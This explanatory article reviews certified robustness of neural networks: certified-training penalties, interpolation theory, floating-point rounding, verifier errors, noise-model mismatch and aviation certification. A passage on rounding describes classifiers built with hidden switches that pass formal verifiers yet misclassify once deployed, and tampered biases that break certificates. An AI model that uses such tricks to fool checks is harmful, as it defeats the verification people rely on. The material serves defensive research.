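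It is much less clear how far the true worst cases fell. Giraud and colleagues say that the figures for ordinary training are loose, partly because the verifier ran out of time. On the 793-node grid, the true worst case lies between 0.75 and 3,820 for the ordinary voltage network and between 0.76 and 4.66 for the penalized one. These ranges overlap, as they do on the other three grids. The largest violations in the test data either barely changed or rose. The penalty clearly made the networks easier to certify, but the results don't prove that it made them safer.

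The penalty had little effect on average accuracy in most cases. Giraud and colleagues score how close the cost of the predicted plan is to the optimum. The power networks' scores did not change, while the voltage networks' scores changed by between −2.0 and +1.4 percentage points. The main exception was the 793-node voltage network, whose match to the reactive power demanded at individual nodes fell from 81.7% to 72.0%. With the penalty, the voltage networks took 12% to 42% longer to train, and the power networks took about the same time.

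The guarantees for the power networks also leave out line flows, because a separate iterative solver calculates these from the networks' predictions and CROWN can't bound the solver's output. On the 300-node grid, the largest line violation in the test data was 1.20 without the penalty and 1.77 with it.

### Training on a wider domain

Another approach, which leaves the loss unchanged, is to train on a wider domain than the one to certify. Venzke and colleagues recommend this because the worst cases of their power-flow MLPs lay at the edges of the training domain. They trained on loads between 60% and 100% of the maximum. When they computed worst cases only for loads between 68% and 92%, every worst case on three grids fell below 20% of its original value.

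This experiment shrank the certified domain instead of widening the training domain. Part of the improvement would occur for any network, because a smaller domain excludes the most extreme inputs. A user who needs a guarantee for the original domain would have to retrain on loads of roughly 52% to 108%, and a network of the same size might then fit less accurately. The extra training data may not exist either. Venzke and colleagues didn't use loads above 100% because the power-flow problem often has no solution there.

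Giraud and colleagues also certified their penalized networks on smaller domains. Nearly all the certified violations approached zero for the power networks as the domain shrank, but large ones remained for the voltage networks even on very small domains. The researchers attribute these to loose bounds on the nonlinear formulas.

### The error that no training can remove

Some worst-case error remains even with unlimited data and exact bounds, because different clean inputs can produce the same measurement. Suppose the true relationship is the ramp and measurements can be off by 0.1. A measurement of 0.5 could come from a clean input of 0.4 or 0.6, whose true values are also 0.4 and 0.6. Any prediction the network makes at 0.5 is off by at least 0.1 for one of those two inputs.

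Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, worked out how this error scales. They consider the squared difference between the prediction at the worst perturbed input and the true value at the clean input, averaged over clean inputs and training sets. With n training examples, d inputs and perturbations of size up to r, the best achievable error for the hardest function in a smoothness class is, up to a constant factor,

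r² + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

Here β measures how smooth the true function is. The formula holds for β of at least 1, and for rougher functions r^(2β) replaces r². The second term is the usual error from limited data. More data reduces it but not the first term, which depends only on the size of the perturbation.

### Fitting noisy labels exactly

A network can also do worse than this limit by fitting its training data too closely. Large networks often "interpolate", meaning they reproduce every training label almost exactly, including its random errors. Earlier work showed that this need not harm accuracy on clean inputs. An interpolating function can follow a good estimate almost everywhere and jump to the noisy labels only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points, where new inputs rarely fall. But a perturbation can move an input into one of those neighbourhoods.

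Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that this damage is unavoidable. They assume that each label is the true value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, that the true function is smooth in the sense above, and that the inputs have a density on the unit cube that is bounded above and away from zero. Let δ now be the largest gap between the fitted function and any training label, so exact interpolation means δ = 0.

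The proof of the lower bound takes a true function that is zero everywhere. Each training label is then pure noise, ξᵢ, and the fitted function must be at least |ξᵢ| − δ away from zero at that training point. An attacker can move a test input to any training point within distance r, so the squared error is at least

max over those points of (|ξᵢ| − δ)²

where any negative |ξᵢ| − δ counts as zero. Averaging this over test inputs and training sets gives the extra error from interpolation. To show that the best interpolating method does no worse, up to a constant factor, Peng and Yang take an optimal estimate and change its values only at the training points.

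The size of the extra error depends on nrᵈ, which is proportional to the expected number of training points within reach of the attacker:

| Largest miss δ | Training points within reach | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| At least a certain constant times √(ln n) | Any number | No effect on the rate |
| At most a fixed multiple of σ | nrᵈ close to zero | Proportional to nrᵈ |
| At most a fixed multiple of σ | nrᵈ of about 1 or more | Does not shrink to zero as n grows |
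| At most a fixed multiple of σ | nrᵈ above a constant times ln n | Grows in proportion to ln(nrᵈ) |

The threshold of √(ln n) makes sense because the true function differs from the noisiest of n labels by about σ√(2 ln n), so allowing errors of that size doesn't rule out a good fit. If δ grows more slowly than √(ln n), the theorem shows that the extra error shrinks more slowly than any power of n once nrᵈ reaches about 1.

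More data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and r = 0.01. With 10 training points, a typical test input has an 18% chance of being within r of at least one of them. With 1,000 points, about 20 are within r, and the largest label error among them is typically 2.1σ. With 100,000 points, the largest error is typically about 3.6σ.

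Peng and Yang saw the same effect in simulations with one input. When the number of training points rose from 80 to 300, the error of an interpolating method under perturbations of up to 0.1 rose from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of a standard method that doesn't interpolate fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

### Whether the theorem covers MLPs in practice

The theorem covers any fitting method that meets its conditions, including an MLP of any size or design. Peng and Yang show that a mean squared training error of at most a constant times σ²/n is sufficient. With 300 examples and a constant of 1, this limit is 1/300 of the label noise's variance. Large networks trained for a long time can reach it, but small networks and those stopped early often do not. The fuel sensor's 32-unit network, for example, is unlikely to reproduce 20,000 noisy labels.

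The extra error also disappears when the labels contain no noise, which is essentially the case for the power-flow networks because a solver calculates their labels. The theorem gives rates with unspecified constants, so it can't provide a numerical limit for a particular network.

In their experiment with real data, Peng and Yang trained an MLP with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units to predict fuel consumption, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, the median clean error rose by 14% between epochs 30 and 1,000, from 0.595 to 0.681. The error under perturbations of up to 0.1, with inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under perturbation was lowest at epoch 20 and the clean error at epoch 30, so stopping slightly before epoch 30 would have improved robustness with little increase in clean error.

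The increase was smaller when the network used all seven predictors, as the theory suggests. If the cars were spread evenly over the input space, a perturbation of 0.1 could reach about 12 training points with two inputs but only 0.004 with seven. The experiment can't show that interpolation caused the whole increase, because long training may also make a network steeper between its training points.

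Certified training discourages a network from fitting its training data exactly. If two training inputs lie within r of each other and their labels differ by 0.5, a network that fits both exactly has a worst-case squared error of at least 0.25 at each. Minimizing the certified loss favours predictions between the two labels.

### How much of the cost comes from loose bounds

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain and any margin above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that margin and has interval bounds within the same margin of the function's true range on every box. Loose bounds are therefore avoidable in principle, whatever continuous function the network has to approximate. The earlier results about |x| and max(x, y) are consistent with this because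 they concern bounds with no error. The theorem gives no training method, though, and the network in the proof uses a grid over the input space, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

There is some evidence that ordinary training can find such networks for simple problems. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trained MLPs to reproduce three standard two-input test functions, penalizing the width of the interval bounds at every hidden unit. The table shows the test error as a multiple of the error without the penalty, averaged over the three functions.

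| Strength of the penalty | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 3.15 | 4.77 | 11.04 |

The weakest penalty reduced the average error and made the bounds much tighter. For one of the functions, with five hidden layers, the gap left by the linear relaxation fell from 351 to 0.24. The time needed to find the network's exact optimum over the whole domain fell from more than 30 minutes to 1.7 seconds. Training took about 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. Stronger penalties flattened the functions too much. Tsay doesn't claim that a mild penalty improves accuracy in general, and these problems have few inputs and no label noise.

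Certified training has reduced accuracy much more for image classifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval arithmetic as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. In their 2023 paper on convex relaxations, Baader and colleagues say that training with intervals severely reduces clean accuracy. Surprisingly, training with tighter relaxations has usually given worse results. One explanation they cite is that the certified loss from a tighter relaxation can jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes it harder to minimize. They suggest that solving this problem could allow tighter relaxations to produce more accurate networks.

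The fuel-sensor study comes closest, for a regression MLP, to separating error caused by loose bounds from error that robustness makes unavoidable. After certified training, the dual bound was only 0.33 percentage points above the exact worst case, so almost none of the remaining certified error came from looseness in the bound. But this doesn't show that the 4-point rise in clean error was unavoidable, because training on the dual bound penalizes any network whose bound is loose, even if that network is both accurate and robust. Training on the exact worst case would test this directly, but it would take about seven to nine months even for 32 units. Exact verification of 1,000 examples took 15 to 20 minutes, and training would repeat it for 20,000 examples in each of 1,000 epochs.

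## Does a proof about the network hold for the system that runs it?

Nearly all the proofs described so far assume that the network computes with exact real numbers and that the input noise fits a stated model. A deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, and no sensor's noise fits a model perfectly. Either difference can make the deployed system violate a proved bound, even if the proof is correct.

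### The order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds away the rest, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. A computer that kept three digits and worked from left to right would compute 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0, because it would round 1,004 to 1,000, but it would compute 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 as 4. In double precision, the standard 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1 (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*).

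Every unit in a network adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, this order can change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Interval arithmetic is practically sound when the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that if the order can vary, some sums fall outside the computed interval. A verifier could look for the order that gives the most extreme result, but they suspect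 that finding this order is NP-hard, and they show that sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find it.

The tests of real verifiers used a handwritten-digit classifier with a hidden switch. One version of the switch adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number, then subtracts that number. In this order, the total is 512. If the large number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0, which makes the network misclassify almost everything. Other versions are triggered by different orders or by a change of precision. The tests covered eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, and β-CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner.

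| Hidden switch | Deployments that triggered it | Verifiers that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Any with the targeted precision | None |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | All 8 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | None |

With the easy switch, the network running in one software library on an ordinary processor classified 98.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time, but 0.11% in batches of ten. Szász and colleagues say the four verifiers that detected the harder switch did so by luck, for example because their intervals happened to be wider.

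These networks were deliberately built so that rounding would break their certificates, so the results don't show how often this happens in networks that nobody has tampered with. The results matter most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. The paper mentions fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error, as one alternative.

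### Adding rounding error to a Lipschitz bound

Rounding also undermines Lipschitz guarantees. Consider a network with a single hidden unit:

ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴

In exact arithmetic, the network's output equals x for every x above zero, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Single precision, the 32-bit format that many networks use, can't store odd numbers just above 2²⁴, so the deployed network outputs 0 for every x from 0 to 1 and jumps to 2 just above 1. Two inputs on either side of 1 therefore have outputs that differ by 2, even when the inputs are very close together.

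Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant L and bounds the rounding error separately. The theorem is about classifiers, but the same argument works for regression. Let f̂ be the deployed network and f the exact one. Going from f̂(x + δ) to f(x + δ) costs at most E₁, a limit on the rounding error anywhere in the noise ball. Going from f(x + δ) to f(x) costs at most Lr. Going back to f̂(x) costs at most E₂, a limit on the rounding error at x. Therefore

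|f̂(x + δ) − f̂(x)| ≤ Lr + E₁ + E₂

Murray finds E₁ and E₂ by tracking the rounding error through the layers. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most slightly more than its spectral norm, then adds new error. When a unit adds n products, the new error is at most about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. This bound holds for any order of addition. In the example with 2⁵³, the bound is about 6 and the actual error is 1.

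For the ramp network at x = 0.5 with noise of size up to 0.1, the formulas give E₁ + E₂ ≈ 0.0000013 in single precision, so the guaranteed limit on the deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.1000013. For the network with the 2²⁴ bias, the correction near x = 1 is about 8. That is too large to be useful, but it is a correct sign that the exact network's guarantee doesn't hold for the network as computed.

The next table shows the effect on trained MLP classifiers, measured as the share of test inputs that Murray could certify. The results in the last column use a tighter correction, based on an extra double-precision run of the network that measures the rounding error at each test input and the size of the values in each layer.

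| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | With the correction | With the correction and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing images | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics, 28 features | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

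Murray traces the much larger loss for the colour photograph network than for the 62-character network to the length of the input vector relative to the noise radius, a ratio of 207 for the photographs and 35 for the characters. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because both networks have the same design. On average, the correction was 1.09 times the Lipschitz term for the photographs and 0.08 times for the characters. The same should apply to regression on raw sensor readings. A pressure of 100,000 with an error of 0.1 would need a large correction, and subtracting a typical value from each reading first would reduce it. The physics data, which is standardized in this way, is the closest to a typical regression problem, and measurement recovered about four-fifths of the loss from the correction there.

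Murray also checked whether the correction is needed in practice by looking for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumes exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found some at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use, between 0.141 and 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found none.

This changed when Murray tampered with the digit classifier, adding a bias of one million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer, much as in the 2²⁴ example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The attack broke 24 of those certificates, and on the other two classifiers it broke 204 and 370. With the correction, none of the tampered networks had any certified images.

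The method doesn't yet cover tanh or sigmoid, and it certified nothing at 16-bit precision. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organizers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report 955 such results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 instances correctly.

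The total combines false proofs with badly documented counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate is an early version by a single developer, who reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Many of its 955 errors may therefore be badly documented counterexamples.

A low count isn't strong evidence of soundness either. SobolBox reports a property as proved when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation, and its developer calls these answers unsound. The organizers still accepted 204 of them. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark addresses this by planting counterexamples that gradient attacks rarely find. The organizers plan to look into scoring tools against such known answers in future competitions.

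Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated a property only when a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another reported a counterexample that met only the relaxed condition. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. Suppose a violation requires an output of at least 1. An output of 1.00001 confirms the violation. An output of 0.99995 is within the tolerance of 0.0001, so the tool receives full points, but the result can't be used against another tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the fixed environment also rounds.

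### Proofs that a small program can check

Verifying an entire verifier is close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output its proof for a much simpler program to check.

Suppose a verifier has to show that the ramp network's prediction never reaches 1.01. Where only the first unit is active, the prediction is x, so a violation needs both x ≤ 1 and 1.01 ≤ x. Adding these inequalities gives x + 1.01 ≤ x + 1, which is impossible. By the Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear systems, any finite set of linear inequalities with no solution has a weighted sum that produces a contradiction of this kind. The verifier records the weights for each case, here 1 and 1. The checker recomputes the sums and confirms that the cases together cover every allowed input.

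The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the verifier Marabou comes with a C++ checker that uses floating point. Rounding could therefore in principle affect the checker too. Researchers have since built a formally verified checker for Marabou's proofs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores all the weights as exact fractions and proves that any contradiction among inequalities in d variables can be shown using at most d + 1 of them, which keeps the proofs short. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes two-part proofs, with one part about a simplified network and the other showing that whatever holds for that network also holds for the original.

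Tools that give probabilistic guarantees don't yet produce checkable proofs, and the competition organizers have only a long-term goal of requiring them from entrants. A checked proof removes doubts about the verifier, but doubts about rounding in the deployed network remain unless the proved property allows for rounding.

### When the noise doesn't fit the model

Errors in the noise model can be far larger than rounding errors. In the earlier sum of 100 inputs with independent Gaussian errors, the result was off by more than 2.58 only 1% of the time. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because the sensors share a power supply, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 1 to 3.3, and the result is off by more than 2.58 over 40% of the time. A worst-case bound holds however the errors are correlated.

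Bias has a similar effect on probabilities. With σ = 0.1, the ramp network's prediction at x = 0.5 falls outside the band from 0.3 to 0.7 about 4.6% of the time. If the sensor also reads 0.1 too high, this rises to 16%.

A worst-case bound certified for a given radius is no longer guaranteed when the noise exceeds that radius. Suppose a sensor's random error never exceeds 0.05, but its reading drifts by 0.01 a month. A certificate with a radius of 0.1 is valid for five months after each calibration. After that, a local certificate gives no limit on how much the output can change, while a global Lipschitz constant still gives one that grows in proportion to the noise.

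A larger radius helps only if the norm suits the real errors. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges that certified accuracy at one L∞ radius doesn't generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of perturbation, or even to the same kind when the inputs come from a very different distribution.

A probability bound can be adjusted to allow for a wrong noise distribution. Let p be the proved limit on the failure probability under the assumed distribution. Let τ be the largest amount by which any set of noise values can be more probable under the real distribution than under the assumed one. The noise values that cause a failure are one such set, so the real failure probability is at most p + τ. In the earlier example of 10,000 samples without a failure, p is 0.00046. But if a real sensor also returns a meaningless value in 1% of readings, τ can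 be as large as 0.01. The limit then rises to about 0.0105, and running more samples from the assumed distribution won't lower it much.

Very small failure probabilities are therefore hard to support. If the limit on failure probability is one in a billion, τ must also be below one in a billion. Showing this from data alone would take billions of fault-free readings, so in practice the claim has to rely on engineering arguments about the sensor.

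### Does a certificate make a system secure?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that researchers have to solve several problems before certificates can provide security in practice. One is "detection without distinction". A certificate shows that the prediction is stable around the input the network received, but not whether an attacker has already altered that input. Suppose the true reading is 0.5 and an attacker changes it to 3. The ramp network predicts 1 for every input from 1 to 5, so a certificate can guarantee that the prediction is constant within 2 of the altered reading, even though it is wrong by 0.5.

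A certificate with radius R at the altered input also covers the clean one if the attacker can't move the input by more than R, so the user doesn't need to tell them apart. Relying on this seems reasonable when something else limits the attacker, such as a second sensor that would expose a larger change. The certificate itself doesn't limit the attacker, and an attacker who knows the radius has good reason to exceed it. In the example, the attacker moved the input by 2.5, which is more than the certified radius of 2.

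An attacker can also exploit the choice of norm to get around the certificate. With 100 inputs and an L2 radius of 0.1, changing one reading by 0.2 goes outside the certified ball, and so does changing every reading by 0.02. An attacker will use whichever is easier to carry out. The certificate still rules out every attack inside the ball, including ones nobody has thought of, but other defences have to handle attacks outside it.

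*MRCert* (2026) certifies image classifiers against attacks that replace a small patch of the picture, and it separately measures how often a method can certify images that already contain such a patch. On the ImageNet photo dataset, its guaranteed score on this measure was 8.2% higher than that of an earlier method, VOT, for one patch size and 3.5% higher for another. A third method had competitive results on clean images but couldn't certify patched ones at all. *MRCert* also warns that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong prediction when the model was already wrong about the clean image.

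Certified robustness also varies with the random seed used for training, which a single percentage doesn't show. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared networks that differed only in that seed. Their certified robustness varied much more than their accuracy, and the variation was larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods. Networks with above-average certified robustness on one test set didn't always keep that advantage on a second. If someone trains several networks and deploys the one with the best certified score, its score will therefore probably be somewhat lower on new data.

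### What aviation asks for

Aviation authorities treat robustness as one part of a larger safety case. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how the usual process would apply to a learned model. The applicant lists the conditions in which the system will operate and how common each one is. A hazard analysis then limits the probability of failure per flight hour to one in a billion for catastrophic failures and one in ten million for the next most severe class.

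The model's allowed failure rate can be much higher if other systems check its output. In one example, a camera-based landing system is allowed to miss the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches. About 46,000 independent test approaches without a failure would be enough to show, at 99% confidence, that the system meets this limit.

Durand and colleagues also want a separate team to keep a certification dataset that the developers never see, with a record of every change. They prefer statistical testing to formal verifiers, which they describe as slow and limited to small feed-forward ReLU networks. That is a serious objection for a camera system, but many regression MLPs are networks of this kind. Durand and colleagues add that noise on individual pixels can represent sensor error but not changes in brightness or scale.

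The bearing-life project by EASA and Collins Aerospace used formal methods more directly. According to slides by Cofer (2023), the project checked the network for stability, robustness and monotonicity, and linked such checks to EASA's assurance objectives. It concluded that the tools need to scale better and apply to more kinds of model. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes a similar property for regression networks that replace a slower calculation. In its example, inputs may change by 5% of their value, and each output must stay between a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). A verifier computes the largest amount by which any output could cross either limit, and the property holds if that amount is zero or less.

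Aviation rules for AI are still being written. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply them to each area of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. Slides by Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

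In a 2026 paper for a regional meeting of aviation authorities, EASA lists the evidence it expects that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including robustness testing, performance monitoring, configuration control and checks that the data are representative. Several of these address problems that a proof about the network does not cover. Configuration control can fix the hardware, software library and batch size, so that the network running on the aircraft is the one that was verified. Monitoring can reveal sensor drift that exceeds the certified radius.
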